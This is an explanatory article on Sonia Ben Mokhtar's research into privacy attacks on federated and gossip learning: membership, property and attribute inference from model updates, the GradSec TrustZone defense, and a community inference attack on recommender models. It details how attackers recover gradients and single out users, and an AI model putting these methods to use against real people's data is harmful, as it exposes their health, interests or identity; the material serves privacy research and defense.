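# Sonia Ben Mokhtar's work on membership and attribute inference attacks against federated models

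## How shared models leak data, and the group's privacy work before 2021

Sonia Ben Mokhtar is a computer scientist in Lyon, France. She is a research director at the CNRS, the French national research organization, and heads DRIM, the distributed systems and information retrieval group of the LIRIS laboratory. Much of her recent work concerns federated learning, in which many participants train one machine learning model together without pooling their data. Each participant, called a client, keeps its raw data on its own device, trains the model there, and sends a model update (gradients or new parameters) to a central server, which combines the updates. Because each client computes its update from its data, someone who sees the update can sometimes infer facts about those data.

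Since 2021, Ben Mokhtar and her co-authors have studied whether such an attacker can tell if a particular record was in the training data, or learn a participant's gender or interests. They have looked at attacks from a compromised phone, a way of finding people with shared interests through recommender models, and membership inference when there is no central server.

Ben Mokhtar's background is in distributed systems. According to her profile on the REDEEM project's site, she received her PhD from Université Pierre et Marie Curie in Paris in 2007, spent two years at University College London, took a CNRS post at LIRIS in October 2009 and began leading DRIM in 2017. She also directs France's national cybersecurity research program with Géraud Canet and Ludovic Mé, and the program has €65 million for 2022 to 2029, according to CNRS's *Renforcer la cybersécurité pour permettre la souveraineté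 numérique* (2026).

In several talks, she has explained her interest in decentralized learning with an argument that starts from online services. The abstract of her 2025 keynote at CLOSER, a cloud computing conference, printed in the conference's *Keynote Lectures*, refers to efforts to decentralize the web so that users regain control of their personal data and decision power is no longer concentrated in a few companies. Online services depend on data and learning algorithms, so both would have to be decentralized too. Her slides for a February 2025 meeting, *Open Challenged in Decentralized (edge) AI*, state that "there will be no decentralized services without decentralized learning."

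Federated learning is only partly decentralized, because a server still combines the participants' model updates. In the June 2025 version of her slides, Ben Mokhtar describes that server as a single point of failure and a possible bottleneck. She also lists as an open question whether decentralization increases or reduces the attack surface.

REDEEM, a project within France's national AI research program, works on the same questions. Gouy-Pailler (2025), in *Federated and decentralized Learning*, presents its rationale as data minimization, since organizations can train models without centralizing sensitive data. REDEEM's *Resilient, Decentralized, and Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* devotes one work package to privacy attacks and Byzantine attacks, in which some participants deviate arbitrarily from the protocol. LIRIS is a partner in the project. Ousmane Touat, a doctoral student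 in the Lyon group, spoke at REDEEM's September 2025 retreat on decentralized learning that would resist both kinds of attack.

### One round of training, and who can see it

Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, divide a federated round into local training, communication and aggregation. The server first sends the current global model, with parameters θ, to a selection of clients. Each client takes a batch B of its own records and computes, for every record x, the gradient of the loss: the direction in which a change of parameters would most increase the model's error on x. It then steps the other way:

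θ_client = θ − η · Σ ∇ℓ(x; θ), summed over the records x in B,

where η is the step size. The client uploads θ_client, the server averages all the uploads into a new global model, and the cycle repeats until the model stops improving.

The same formula shows how data leaks. The server has both the θ it sent out and the θ_client it receives, so it can subtract one from the other to obtain the summed gradients, up to the factor η. If the batch held a single record, this sum is that record's gradient. Clients usually take many steps over many records before uploading, which makes each record's contribution harder to isolate but does not remove it.

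Another client has less information, since it receives only the global model. It can still compare two successive versions and subtract its own contribution, which leaves a mixture of the other clients' updates. If only two clients took part in the round, the remainder is exactly the other client's update. Malicious software on a client's phone has access to the same information as that client, and may also read the gradients and intermediate values in memory during training.

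All of these attackers know more than an outsider who can only query a finished model, because, as Bai and colleagues point out, they can collect many versions of the model while it trains. Most of the work discussed here assumes an honest-but-curious attacker, who follows the protocol but tries to learn private information from what they can see. A malicious attacker could also tamper with the model to make it leak more.

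Gossip learning has no server, and its participants are called nodes. A node trains its model on its own data, sends the model directly to one or more neighbors, averages the models it receives with its own, and trains again. No single party sees everything, but a curious neighbor receives one node's model, whereas a federated client would get only a global average. That model also contains traces of the nodes it was averaged with earlier. This mixing dilutes the trace of any one node's data, so what an attacker learns depends partly on the attacker's position in the network.

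### Membership, attributes and properties

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. Bai and colleagues give the example of a cancer prediction model, where an attacker who learns that someone's medical record was used to train it may infer that the person has cancer. The reliability of that inference depends on how much the attacker knows about the dataset, because membership is much weaker evidence of cancer if the dataset also included healthy controls.

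The attack works because a model tends to fit the records it trained on a little better than new records. In the simplest version, the attacker computes the model's loss on a record and labels it a member if the loss is below a threshold. Another version, which the survey traces to Shokri and colleagues, takes more computation because it uses shadow models. The attacker trains these imitation models on similar data, knowing which records went in, and then trains a classifier to tell members from non-members by a model's outputs. In federated learning, the attacker can also track a record's loss from round to round.

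An attribute inference attack deduces a participant's sensitive attribute from a model or its updates. Suppose an attacker knows everything in a patient's record except whether the patient smokes. The attacker can try both values and keep the one that better fits the update from the patient's device. *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* describes attacks of this kind by adversaries who either eavesdrop on messages or interfere with training. These attacks improved on earlier methods, especially when data differed between clients, as is normal in federated learning.

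A property inference attack detects whether the data behind an update have some property, even one unrelated to the model's task. If clients train a model to recognize smiles, an attacker might detect that one client's photographs mostly show people with glasses, because glasses also affect the gradients.

Papers use the last two terms loosely. Ben Mokhtar's slides, for instance, describe "data property attacks" that infer sensitive properties about the participants, which fits both terms. The standard difficult case is inferring gender from updates computed on face images. Technically this is property inference, because the attacker detects a feature of the pictures in the batch rather than filling in a missing field of a known record. If the pictures are selfies, though, the inferred gender is also an attribute of the phone's owner, which explains why papers switch between the terms.

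### Scoring an attack

Most attacks score each record, and the attacker answers "member" when the score is above a chosen threshold. Attack accuracy is the share of correct answers at that threshold. It is easy to interpret when the test contains equal numbers of members and non-members, since guessing then gives 50%. It is misleading on an unbalanced test, because if one record in a hundred is a member, an attacker who always answers "non-member" is right 99% of the time.

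AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 means random guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

AUC and accuracy both average over everybody, so they can hide a few badly exposed people. In an invented test with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, fifty of the members have unusual records. The attack scores those fifty above every non-member but does no better than chance on the other 950 members. The AUC is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, and the best possible accuracy is 52.5%. Both figures are close to chance, even though the attack identifies fifty members without error.

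The true positive rate at 1% false positives reveals them. The evaluator sets the threshold so that the attack wrongly flags at most 10 of the 1,000 non-members, then counts the members above it. Here, those are the fifty plus about ten of the rest, or 6% of members, compared with 1% for guessing. If an attack had the same AUC but its small advantage were spread evenly over all members, with bell-shaped scores, it would reach only about 1.3%.

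Even this measure needs careful interpretation when members are rare. Among 100 members and 100,000 outsiders, the same attack would correctly flag about six members and wrongly flag 1,000 outsiders.

### Generic defenses

Differential privacy is a formal limit, set by a budget ε, on how much one record can change what someone releases. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs, the randomized procedure M must satisfy Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. In training, this usually means clipping each contribution and adding random noise, which somewhat reduces accuracy. Differential privacy also limits membership inference, because an attack's true positive rate can be at most e^ε times its false positive rate. With ε = 1, an attacker who accepts 1% false positives finds at most 2.7% of members. With ε = 5, the bound at that false positive rate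 is above 100%, so it gives no protection.

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the clients' combined update. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the masks cancel in the sum. The server can still attack the sum, and it can no longer check individual updates for sabotage. This is one reason Ben Mokhtar lists as an open question whether privacy is compatible with resilience to Byzantine nodes.

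A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose contents the device's ordinary software cannot read. Training inside one can hide gradients even from a compromised operating system, although the protected memory is often small. The group had worked with this hardware before it turned to federated learning. LIRIS's *Sonia Ben Mokhtar* page lists X-Search (2017), a private web search system that she built on Intel's SGX enclaves with Antoine Boutet, Pascal Felber, Marcelo Pasin, Rafael Pires and Valerio Schiavoni.

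### From released location data to shared models

Before 2021 the group's privacy attacks targeted data that someone had already collected, above all mobility traces, which are sequences of latitude, longitude and time from a person's phone. Vincent Primault, Boutet, Ben Mokhtar and Lionel Brunie wrote in their survey *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (2018) that such traces can reveal a home, a workplace or even religious and political preferences. Even with the names removed, traces are vulnerable to re-identification attacks, which LIRIS's *Location Privacy* defines as building a profile of each known user from past movements and then linking an anonymous trace to one of the profiles.

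These attacks differ in the form of the profile. *AP-Attack* (Maouche, Ben Mokhtar and Bouchenak, 2017) used heat maps, which show how a person's presence is spread over the areas of a city. On four real datasets, it re-identified up to 79% of users in unprotected data, 27% more than two established attacks. The datasets that LIRIS lists for the team's experiments are small, ranging from 42 users in Geolife, mostly in Beijing, to 536 San Francisco cab drivers in Cabspotting. Picking the right person out of a few hundred candidates is easier than out of a whole city, so the rate is not a reliable forecast for large services.

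Maouche, Ben Mokhtar and Bouchenak (2018) then used heat maps for protection in *HMC*, short for HeatMap Confusion. Earlier methods mostly altered individual coordinates and left the overall pattern of movement recognizable, whereas HMC alters the whole pattern. They reported that it protected 87% of users against re-identification, compared with 43% to 79% for other methods. Protection has little value if the data become useless, so the share of users who were protected and whose data kept a high utility is more informative. That share was 75% for HMC and 4% to 43% for the others.

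There were still some users whom no single method could protect. Besma Khalfoun, Mohamed Maouche, Ben Mokhtar and Sara Bouchenak compared these users to patients with an orphan disease, and named their system *MooD* (2019) after the comparison. It combines several protection methods and checks the re-identification risk before anyone publishes the data. According to Khalfoun's 2022 thesis summary, MooD needs a trusted proxy server for this check. This is a weakness because users must send the server their raw traces before they know whether the traces are safe to share.

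EDEN used federated learning to get around this. Phones jointly train a model of re-identification risk, and each phone uses it to choose the protection method and settings that best resist re-identification for its own trace, without the raw trace leaving the device. Yanis Meziani, Khalfoun and colleagues (2020) presented an early version in *Enforcing Adaptive Location Privacy with Federated Learning*. Khalfoun, Ben Mokhtar, Bouchenak and Vlad Nitu developed the full system and, in *EDEN* (2021), found that it balanced privacy and utility better than existing protection methods on five real mobility datasets.

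With EDEN, users no longer had to trust a server with their raw traces, but their phones still had to send model updates. Researchers elsewhere had already found that such updates can identify people. *Understanding and Controlling Deanonymization in Federated Learning* (2018) reports experiments in which an attacker matched updates for an image classifier to the people who sent them, with 19 to 175 times the accuracy of chance on one photo dataset. The attack was still possible when the attacker had only one earlier example from the target. The method is broadly the same as AP-Attack's, but uses model updates instead of location traces.

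Several researchers who had worked on location privacy in Lyon moved to federated learning. Maouche, whose 2019 PhD was on location privacy, took a postdoctoral post on privacy-preserving federated learning with Ben Mokhtar, Boutet and Jérémie Decouchant, according to Maouche's personal page. Ben Mokhtar and Nitu worked with Aghiles Ait Messaoud and Schiavoni on GradSec, which they presented in October 2021 as a defense against inference from model updates.

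## 2021–2022: attacks from a compromised phone and the GradSec defense

GradSec began as Aghiles Ait Messaoud's final project as an engineering student, which ran from March to September 2021, according to the slides of his talk *GradSec* (2022). The three-page workshop paper *GradSec* (Ait Messaoud, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2021) outlined the defense. *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone* (Ait Messaoud, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2022) gave the full design and the experiments.

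Secure aggregation and the noise that clients add for differential privacy are meant to stop a curious server. Neither helps if the attacker is on the phone, because the phone must compute its exact gradients before it can mask them or add noise.

The attacker in the GradSec work has physical access to the device and root privileges, which give full control of its ordinary operating system. It is honest-but-curious and only reads what is in memory. The team assumed that secure hardware or secure aggregation already protected the server.

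Malware on a phone can spy on the phone's owner, and a curious owner can use the successive global models to spy on the other clients. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) describes the same threat and points out that a compromised client exposes both the accumulated gradient update, just before the client encrypts it, and the gradient of each single example during training, which a server would not normally see.

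### Three attacks adapted to the client

Ait Messaoud and colleagues adapted three attacks that other researchers had published in 2019. They describe the originals as server-side attacks and modified them to run on a client.

In the data reconstruction attack of Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han, the attacker tries to recover a training image. The attacker starts with a random image, computes its gradient, and keeps adjusting the image until its gradient matches the one observed on the phone.

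The membership inference attack comes from Milad Nasr, Reza Shokri and Amir Houmansadr. The attacker starts with some records known to be in the training data and others known not to be. They run each record through the federated model, compute its gradients, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. To test a new record, they compute its gradients the same way and give them to the classifier, which returns the probability that it was in the training data.

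A supply of known members gives the attacker a big advantage. Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez (2025), in *An Efficient Gradient-Based Inference Attack for Federated Learning*, call the assumption that the attacker has one unrealistic in most cases. They also note that the attack requires a lot of computation, because for every record the attacker computes the loss, the outputs of all layers and the gradient for every parameter.

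Luca Melis, Congzheng Song, Emiliano De Cristofaro and Vitaly Shmatikov developed the property inference attack. The attacker needs their own data, some with the property of interest and some without it, such as photographs of women and of men. They save the global model in each round, use these copies to compute gradients for batches of both kinds, and train a classifier on the gradients. They then subtract consecutive global models to obtain the other clients' combined update, and use the classifier to estimate whether the data behind it had the property. This attack takes many rounds, whereas the other two can succeed in one.

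### Two ways to recover a gradient

All three attacks depend on gradients, and an attacker on the phone can get them in two ways. The first is the subtraction that a curious server can also do, but for one layer and one training step at a time. If W_old and W_new are the layer's weights before and after the step, η is the learning rate and dW is the gradient, then

W_new = W_old − η · dW, so dW = (W_old − W_new) / η.

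For example, if a weight falls from 0.50 to 0.48 with a learning rate of 0.1, its gradient was 0.2. (The corresponding equation in the 2022 paper has the two weights in the wrong order, which reverses the sign but makes no practical difference to an attacker.)

The second way is to follow the calculation itself. In the forward pass, layer l takes the previous layer's output A_{l−1}, multiplies it by its weights W_l to get Z_l, and applies an activation function f to get its own output A_l. In the backward pass, called back-propagation, the phone works out how much each layer contributed to the error. For the last layer, n, the error signal δ_n is the difference between the predictions Ŷ and the true labels Y, divided by the number of records m in the batch. Each earlier layer's signal comes from the layer after it:

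δ_n = (Ŷ − Y) / m

δ_l = (W_{l+1} · δ_{l+1}) ∗ f′(Z_l)

dW_l = δ_l · A_{l−1}

In the second line, ∗ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and f′ is the slope of the activation function. Convolutional layers use a convolution in place of the ordinary product. An attacker who can read a layer's error signal and input can therefore multiply them to get the gradient without comparing weights. To close both leaks for layer l, GradSec has to hide W_l, Z_l, A_{l−1} and δ_l, along with the operations that use them.

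### Shielding some of the layers

GradSec hides these values in TrustZone, the trusted execution environment in the ARM processors that most phones use. The server sends the weights of the shielded layers to the secure memory over a protected channel, so the phone's ordinary software can't read them. The server selects only clients whose hardware supports this.

A TrustZone application typically has only 3 to 5 MB of secure memory, too little to shield the whole model. DarkneTZ, an earlier system from another group, therefore shields only some layers, which must be adjacent. This wastes secure memory when defending against several attacks at once. Reconstruction relies mostly on the early convolutional layers, which detect edges and other simple features, while membership inference relies mostly on the dense layers at the end, which produce the classification. To defend against both, DarkneTZ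 must also shield every layer in between.

In GradSec's static mode, the server chooses which layers to protect before training starts and doesn't change them. The layers need not be adjacent, so the server can choose layers 2 and 5 of a five-layer model and leave layers 3 and 4 unprotected.

The dynamic mode defends against property inference, which can use gradients from the whole model. A window of adjacent shielded layers moves between rounds, and the server sets the share of rounds the window spends in each position. A two-layer window has four positions in a five-layer model. With the distribution [0.2, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1], it covers layers 1 and 2 in 20% of rounds, layers 2 and 3 in 10%, layers 3 and 4 in 60%, and layers 4 and 5 in 10%. Layers 3 and 4 are each hidden in 70% of rounds, and layer 5 in only 10%.

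The team chose this distribution by training attack models against different distributions and keeping the one that weakened the attack most on validation data. They then measured the result on separate test data.

### Effect on the attacks

For reconstruction and membership inference, the team used CIFAR-100, a dataset of 60,000 small images in 100 classes. They tested the image classifiers LeNet-5, which had four convolutional layers and one dense layer, and AlexNet, which had five convolutional and three dense layers. For property inference, they used LeNet-5 and Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of face photographs.

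Shielding LeNet-5's second layer was enough to blur the reconstructed images. The attack did not produce a clear image on AlexNet even without shielding, so this test is weak evidence for the defense.

Membership inference was harder to stop. On LeNet-5, shielding the last layer lowered the attack's AUC from 0.95 to 0.85, and shielding the last four layers brought little further benefit. Results were better on AlexNet, where the AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.59 when the team shielded all three dense layers and the attacker used the convolutional ones. It fell to 0.56 when they shielded only the first dense layer and the attacker used the other two. Shielding one layer is still no safer than shielding three, because the attacker could use the convolutional gradients instead and reach 0.59.

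Property inference on LFW had an AUC of 0.99 without protection. Fixed shielding barely affected it until most of the model was in the enclave:

| Shielded layers | AUC of property inference |
|---|---|
| None | 0.99 |
| Layers 3 and 4, fixed | 0.99 |
| Layers 3 to 5, fixed | 0.95 |
| Layers 2 to 5, fixed | 0.85 |
| Moving window of two layers | 0.78 |
| Moving window of three layers | 0.77 |
| Moving window of four layers | 0.80 |

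A moving window of two layers therefore worked better than four fixed layers. This may be because the classifier combines gradients from many rounds, and the window hides gradients from different layers each time.

### Time and memory

The team measured overhead on a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a small, inexpensive computer with an ARM processor, by training LeNet-5 on CIFAR-100 in batches of 32 images.

| Shielded layers | Intended to stop | Time per round | Extra time | Peak secure memory |
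|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.2 s | – | 0 |
| Layer 2 | Reconstruction | 2.7 s | 20% | 0.57 MB |
| Layer 5 | Membership inference | 6.9 s | 212% | 0.70 MB |
| Layers 2 and 5 | Both | 7.4 s | 235% | 1.27 MB |
| Moving window of two layers | Property inference | 3.5 s (average) | 58% | 1.69 MB |
| Layers 2 to 5, as in DarkneTZ | All three | 8.1 s | 266% | 1.84 MB |

The text of the paper gives 53% for the moving window, but the measured times support the higher figure.

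Compared with DarkneTZ, static GradSec saved about 8% of the training time and 30% of the secure memory when it defended against reconstruction and membership inference together. Against property inference, dynamic GradSec saved about 56% of the time and 8% of the memory.

Almost all of the time savings come from reserving secure memory for the weights before each round, a step that is slow for layer 5, which has 76,800 parameters. Without this step, protecting layers 2 to 5, protecting only layers 2 and 5, and using the moving window would all take about 2.4 seconds per round. The moving window is faster mainly because it rarely includes layer 5. If the software could reserve the memory once and reuse it, most of GradSec's speed advantage over DarkneTZ would probably disappear, though its memory advantage would remain.

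*Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* also reports that GradSec is much faster than PPFL, a system that trains one layer at a time inside the enclave.

 Ait Messaoud and colleagues measured GradSec only against DarkneTZ, however, so their experiments cannot confirm the advantage that *Poisoning Prevention* (2024) describes.

### How much protection remains in practice

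GradSec weakened these attacks but did not stop them. The AUC was still 0.78 for property inference and 0.85 for membership inference on LeNet-5, both far above random guessing. Widening the window did not consistently lower the AUC, which went from 0.78 to 0.77 and then rose to 0.80.

A low AUC can also hide how exposed some people are. In *FedMIA* (2025), Zhu, Li and colleagues compared several membership attacks on AlexNet and CIFAR-100. One attack with an AUC of 0.85 identified 55% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate, and another with an AUC of only 0.61 identified 21%. The attacks and setting differed from those used to test GradSec, but the results show that even GradSec's best AUCs, 0.56 to 0.59, could leave some records easy to identify.

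Another problem is that the security tests simulated the enclave's shielding instead of attacking a real enclave. The team ran the attacks in ordinary software and deleted the protected layers' gradients from the attacker's data. For the moving window, they replaced the missing gradients with average values. The tests therefore measure what an attacker can learn from the remaining gradients, assuming the attacker cannot obtain the missing ones.

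The back-propagation formulas give a reason to doubt that assumption when a shielded layer has unshielded neighbors. If only layer 2 is in the enclave, ordinary memory still holds layer 1's output, layer 3's weights and error signal, and the output that layer 2 passes to layer 3. With common activation functions, an attacker can get the slope f′(Z_2) from layer 2's output, and then has everything needed to calculate layer 2's gradient. Shielding adjacent layers blocks this direct calculation, because the values that pass between them stay inside the enclave. If layer 1 runs outside the enclave, the training images must also be in ordinary memory, because they are its input.

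Ben Mokhtar's group later acknowledged other limits of GradSec. Its study of gossip learning, *Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks* (2024), describes the hardware requirements as demanding and the approach as vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical or timing traces of a computation. The work it cites for this concerns Intel's SGX rather than TrustZone, but *SoK* (2025) treats such leaks as a weakness of trusted hardware in general and adds that "oblivious" techniques, which make a program's visible behavior independent of its data, can usually mitigate them. However, these techniques can add substantial overhead. *TENNOR* (2026), which presents a system that hides memory-access patterns during training, reports that the overhead of adding a standard oblivious memory scheme would have been prohibitive.

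Independent tests of partly shielded models have also been discouraging. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tested five such schemes, including DarkneTZ with its last layer shielded. The attacker copied the exposed layers into a public model of the same design, trained the copy on the protected model's outputs, and used it for membership inference. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the attack was right about 64% of the time against DarkneTZ, compared with about 70% with no shielding and 50% with the whole model shielded. DarkneTZ therefore removed less than a third of the attacker's advantage.

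Zhang and colleagues found no general rule for how much of a model to shield, because the amount needed varied with the model and the data. They attribute this to developers training the whole model on private data before deciding which part to hide, by which time every layer may contain private information. They propose keeping a public model outside the enclave and training only small additional parts, which stay inside. They studied finished models rather than federated training and did not test GradSec, but GradSec also trains its exposed layers on private data, so the same concern applies.

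### Stronger membership attacks since 2022

Newer attacks need less prior knowledge than the one GradSec faced, and some identify members with very few false positives. In FedMIA, the attacker is a curious server that sees every client's update. For a given record, the server computes the gradient that the record would produce and measures how closely each client's update matches its direction. It uses the other clients' scores to estimate how a client that did not train on the record would score. If the target client's score is unusually high compared with that estimate, round after round, the record is probably in the target's data.

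With ten clients and 300 rounds, FedMIA found about 67% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate against AlexNet trained on CIFAR-100, with an AUC of 0.89. The next-best attack found 55%. FedMIA found over 98% when the clients had very different mixes of classes, but membership is easier to guess then because a record's class alone can suggest which client holds it. Zhu and colleagues note that secure aggregation blocks the attack, but they consider its overhead an obstacle to deployment. GradSec would not help against FedMIA because it leaves server-side protection to other methods.

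The December 2025 attack by Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez can run on either the server or a client. It reduces each record to one number per round, the size of its last-layer gradient, and tracks how this number changes during training. The attacker learns the typical pattern from a model trained on similar data, so needs none of the victim's records. On CIFAR-100 with three participants, the AUC was 0.95 for a curious server and 0.78 for a curious client, which could tell only that a record belonged to one of the other participants. The client's attack added only 5% to the training time. CS-MIA, an earlier attack based on prediction confidence, performed about as well but works only on classifiers, while the new attack also works on models that predict quantities.

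An attacker can also use the same gradient measurements to infer a missing attribute. In a test on breast cancer data, a curious server inferred whether a tumor's area was large or small with an AUC of 0.93. Each participant had only 100 training records, which makes each record's influence on the model easier to detect.

Language models have the same weakness. *FISGuard* (2026) describes ProjRes, a membership attack on federated language models. Like GradSec's second leak, it relies on a linear layer's gradient being a product of the layer's inputs and error signals. The gradient therefore retains the directions of those inputs, and the attacker checks how well a candidate text's internal representation fits them. The residual, the part that does not fit, differs between members and non-members. *FISGuard* proposes redesigning the linear layers before private training begins, so that their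 gradients lack the structure ProjRes needs.

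## 2023–2025: finding people with shared interests through recommender models

Ben Mokhtar and her co-authors used New York check-ins from Foursquare, an app where people record the places they visit, to simulate users training a recommender system together. They then tried to find the users who most often went to health-related places. The attacker saw the users' models but none of their check-ins, and picked out three people. Health-related places made up 68% of those users' visits, compared with 6.7% across the whole dataset.

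The result narrows a search from about a thousand people to three, but it isn't a diagnosis, because someone who often goes to a hospital may be a patient or may work there.

The group invented this attack, whereas in the GradSec study it adapted attacks by others. *Community Detection Attack Against Collaborative Learning-Based Recommender Systems* (2023) described the first version. The final version, *Inferring Communities of Interest in Collaborative Learning-based Recommender Systems*, appeared at ICDCS in 2025 and renamed the attack the "community inference attack." Yacine Belal, Mohamed Maouche, Ben Mokhtar and Anthony Simonet-Boulogne wrote both versions.

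The group had already used the signal behind the community inference attack, but to improve recommendations rather than to spy on people. *PEPPER* (Belal, Bellet and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommender built on gossip learning. Each node tests the models it receives on some of its own data and gives better models more weight in the average. If its own model scores 0.4 and a neighbor's scores 0.6, the new model is 40% its own and 60% the neighbor's. The node also keeps its best-scoring neighbors, because a model that predicts its tastes well probably comes from someone with similar tastes. This improved the hit ratio, a measure of how often relevant items appear in the recommendations, by up to 9%. Belal and colleagues assumed that all users were honest and none were curious.

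### How the attack works

The attacker first chooses target items, such as clinics, gay bars or political videos, that represent an interest. This requires no private data because a service's catalog is usually public.

The honest-but-curious attacker then collects models. In federated learning, it is the server, which receives a model from every client it selects. In gossip learning, it is one node, or several that pool the models they receive.

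A user's model changes from round to round, so the final version of the attack smooths the successive models with momentum, a running average. In its usual form, the attacker keeps an average v_u for each user u and updates it whenever a new model Θ_u arrives:

v_u ← β · v_u + (1 − β) · Θ_u,

where β, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the older models keep.

Next, the attacker uses each user's smoothed model to predict how relevant the target items are to that user, and averages the predictions:

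score(u) = (1 / |T|) · Σ ŷ(u, i), summed over the items i in the target set T.

In generalized matrix factorization (GMF), one of the two recommendation models in the experiments, the prediction is

ŷ(u, i) = σ(h · (e_u ∗ e_i)).

Here e_u and e_i are embeddings, short lists of numbers that represent the user's tastes and the item's characteristics. The model multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the results weighted by h, and uses the function σ to turn the total into a probability. Training on a user's history raises the predictions for the items in it and for similar items. The attacker ranks the users by score and keeps the top K.

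The community inference attack takes little computation because it ranks users' models against each other. An attacker who looks at only one model can't easily tell whether a score of 0.7 is high, because popular items score well for almost everyone. Many membership attacks solve this by training shadow models to learn what a normal score looks like. The community inference attack instead compares scores across users' models. Every model scores the same items, so an item's general popularity affects all the scores and largely cancels out.

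However, the attack has to return K people even if fewer than K share the interest. The attacker must guess the community's size and can't tell which names on the list are wrong.

### How many members it finds

The experiments used films from MovieLens and New York check-ins from two location services, Foursquare and Gowalla. The second recommendation model, PRME-G, predicts the next place a person will visit based on their preferences, their current location and the distance. It doesn't apply to films, so the team ran it only on the two location datasets.

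To avoid depending on a few hand-picked interests, the team took the target items from each user's history in turn. The "true" community was the K = 50 users whose histories overlapped most with that set, measured as the number of shared items divided by the number of items in either history. Accuracy is the share of those 50 users that the attack found.

On MovieLens, which has 943 users, picking 50 people at random finds 2.7 of the true members on average. The attack on federated GMF found about 29, an accuracy of 57.4%. Across all datasets and both models, average accuracy in federated learning ranged from 18.4% to 57.4%.

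The formula that Belal and colleagues give for random guessing is K/N, where N is the number of users. The baselines they print match it for only one of the three datasets:

| Dataset | Users | 50/N | Printed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 943 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Foursquare | 1,083 | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| Gowalla | 718 | 7.0% | 5% |

The printed baselines would be right if the datasets had about 1,390 Foursquare users and 1,000 Gowalla users. The federated results still hold after the correction, since even 18.4% is well above guessing. The correction matters more in gossip learning, where a single attacker reached only 5.8% to 14.6%. With PRME-G on Gowalla, the range was 5.8% to 6.6%, which is no better than guessing at the corrected rate of 7.0%, though the printed baseline of 5% makes it look like a small leak.

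A lone gossip node does badly partly because it doesn't receive everyone's model. In the 2023 experiments, each node sent its model to three others at a time, and a single attacker received models from only 38% to 49% of the people it was looking for. Receiving that many also took many rounds, and models reveal most about their users early in training. On Gowalla, the federated attack on GMF found 41% of members at round 10 and 12% at round 200. The main accuracy figures from 2023 are for the best round, which a real attacker would have to guess, although stopping early would be a sensible choice in federated learning.

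Colluding nodes can make up for much of this. When 20% of nodes pooled their models, accuracy rose to 45%. In the 2023 version, which had no smoothing, the same share of colluders reached only 19% on Foursquare, and going from 10% to 20% of nodes didn't help. Belal and colleagues thought this was partly because colluders compare models from different stages of training. Smoothing may have reduced this problem, though the two versions could differ in other ways. On MovieLens, 20% is about 190 nodes, which is a lot, but a single attacker might be able to register that many accounts on an open network.

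These averages hide large differences between attackers. The 2023 version includes a breakdown for GMF on Foursquare:

| Setting | Median accuracy | Top 10% of attackers, at least | Top 1% of attackers, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated server | 38% | 64% | 100% |
| One gossip node | 0% | 11% | 40% |
| 20% of gossip nodes | 7% | 36% | 60% |

For at least 1% of target sets, the federated server found all 50 members. At least half of single gossip attackers found nobody, although random guessing would find nobody only about 9% of the time. Most gossip attackers therefore do worse than guessing, while a few learn a great deal, perhaps because of which neighbors they happened to encounter.

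### Using membership or attribute inference instead

An attacker could also use membership inference to look for a community, by testing whether each target item was in each user's training data and ranking users by the number of matches. When the team tried this, this method found 36% of members, compared with 57% for the community inference attack. Membership inference is more precise than the attacker needs. Someone who visits many gay bars, but none on the attacker's list, has no matches. Their model may still rate the listed bars highly, because similar people go to both sets of bars.

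The team also tried attribute inference, treating community membership as the hidden attribute. This identified 40% of members, compared with 62% for the community inference attack, but the comparison covered only one community, so it is weaker evidence. Attribute inference also requires the attacker to learn what members' models look like, and to do so again for each new community.

Attribute inference can be much more accurate when the attacker already knows most of a person's record. *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks*, by a French team that doesn't include Ben Mokhtar, concerns models that predict quantities such as income. The attacker, who also knows the true value of the predicted quantity, first estimates the model that the client would have trained alone, then chooses the value of the missing field that gives the smallest prediction error.

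For linear regression with a yes-or-no sensitive attribute, the team proved that the attack's accuracy is at least 1 − 4E/θ², where E is the model's mean squared error on the client's data and θ is the attribute's weight in the model. If E is 4% of θ², the attack is right at least 84% of the time. The attack works best on a model that fits the client's data closely and gives the sensitive attribute a large weight.

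In tests on census records from Louisiana, a passive attacker who only watched the training inferred gender with 75% accuracy, compared with 60% for an earlier method based on gradients. An attacker who tampered with the client's model for 50 more rounds reached 94%. On medical insurance records, the passive attacker was 96% accurate at inferring whether people smoked, compared with 87% for the earlier method.

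These percentages aren't comparable with the 57% for community inference, because random guessing is right about half the time for gender but only about 5% of the time when picking 50 names out of 943. The community attacker also starts with only a list of items. Both attacks work better when a client's model reflects that client's data rather than everyone's, which is also what makes personalized recommendations useful.

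### Sharing less, or adding noise

The simplest defense the group tested, called Share less, keeps each user's embedding on their device and shares only the item embeddings and the other common parameters. In GMF, the attacker then lacks e_u, the part of the model that describes the user most directly. The item embeddings still leak information about the user, because local training mainly changes the embeddings of items in that user's history.

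In federated learning, Share less reduced the attack's accuracy on MovieLens from 57.4% to 39.4%, which is still more than seven times the accuracy of random guessing. It worked better against colluding gossip nodes, reducing accuracy from 45% to 16%.

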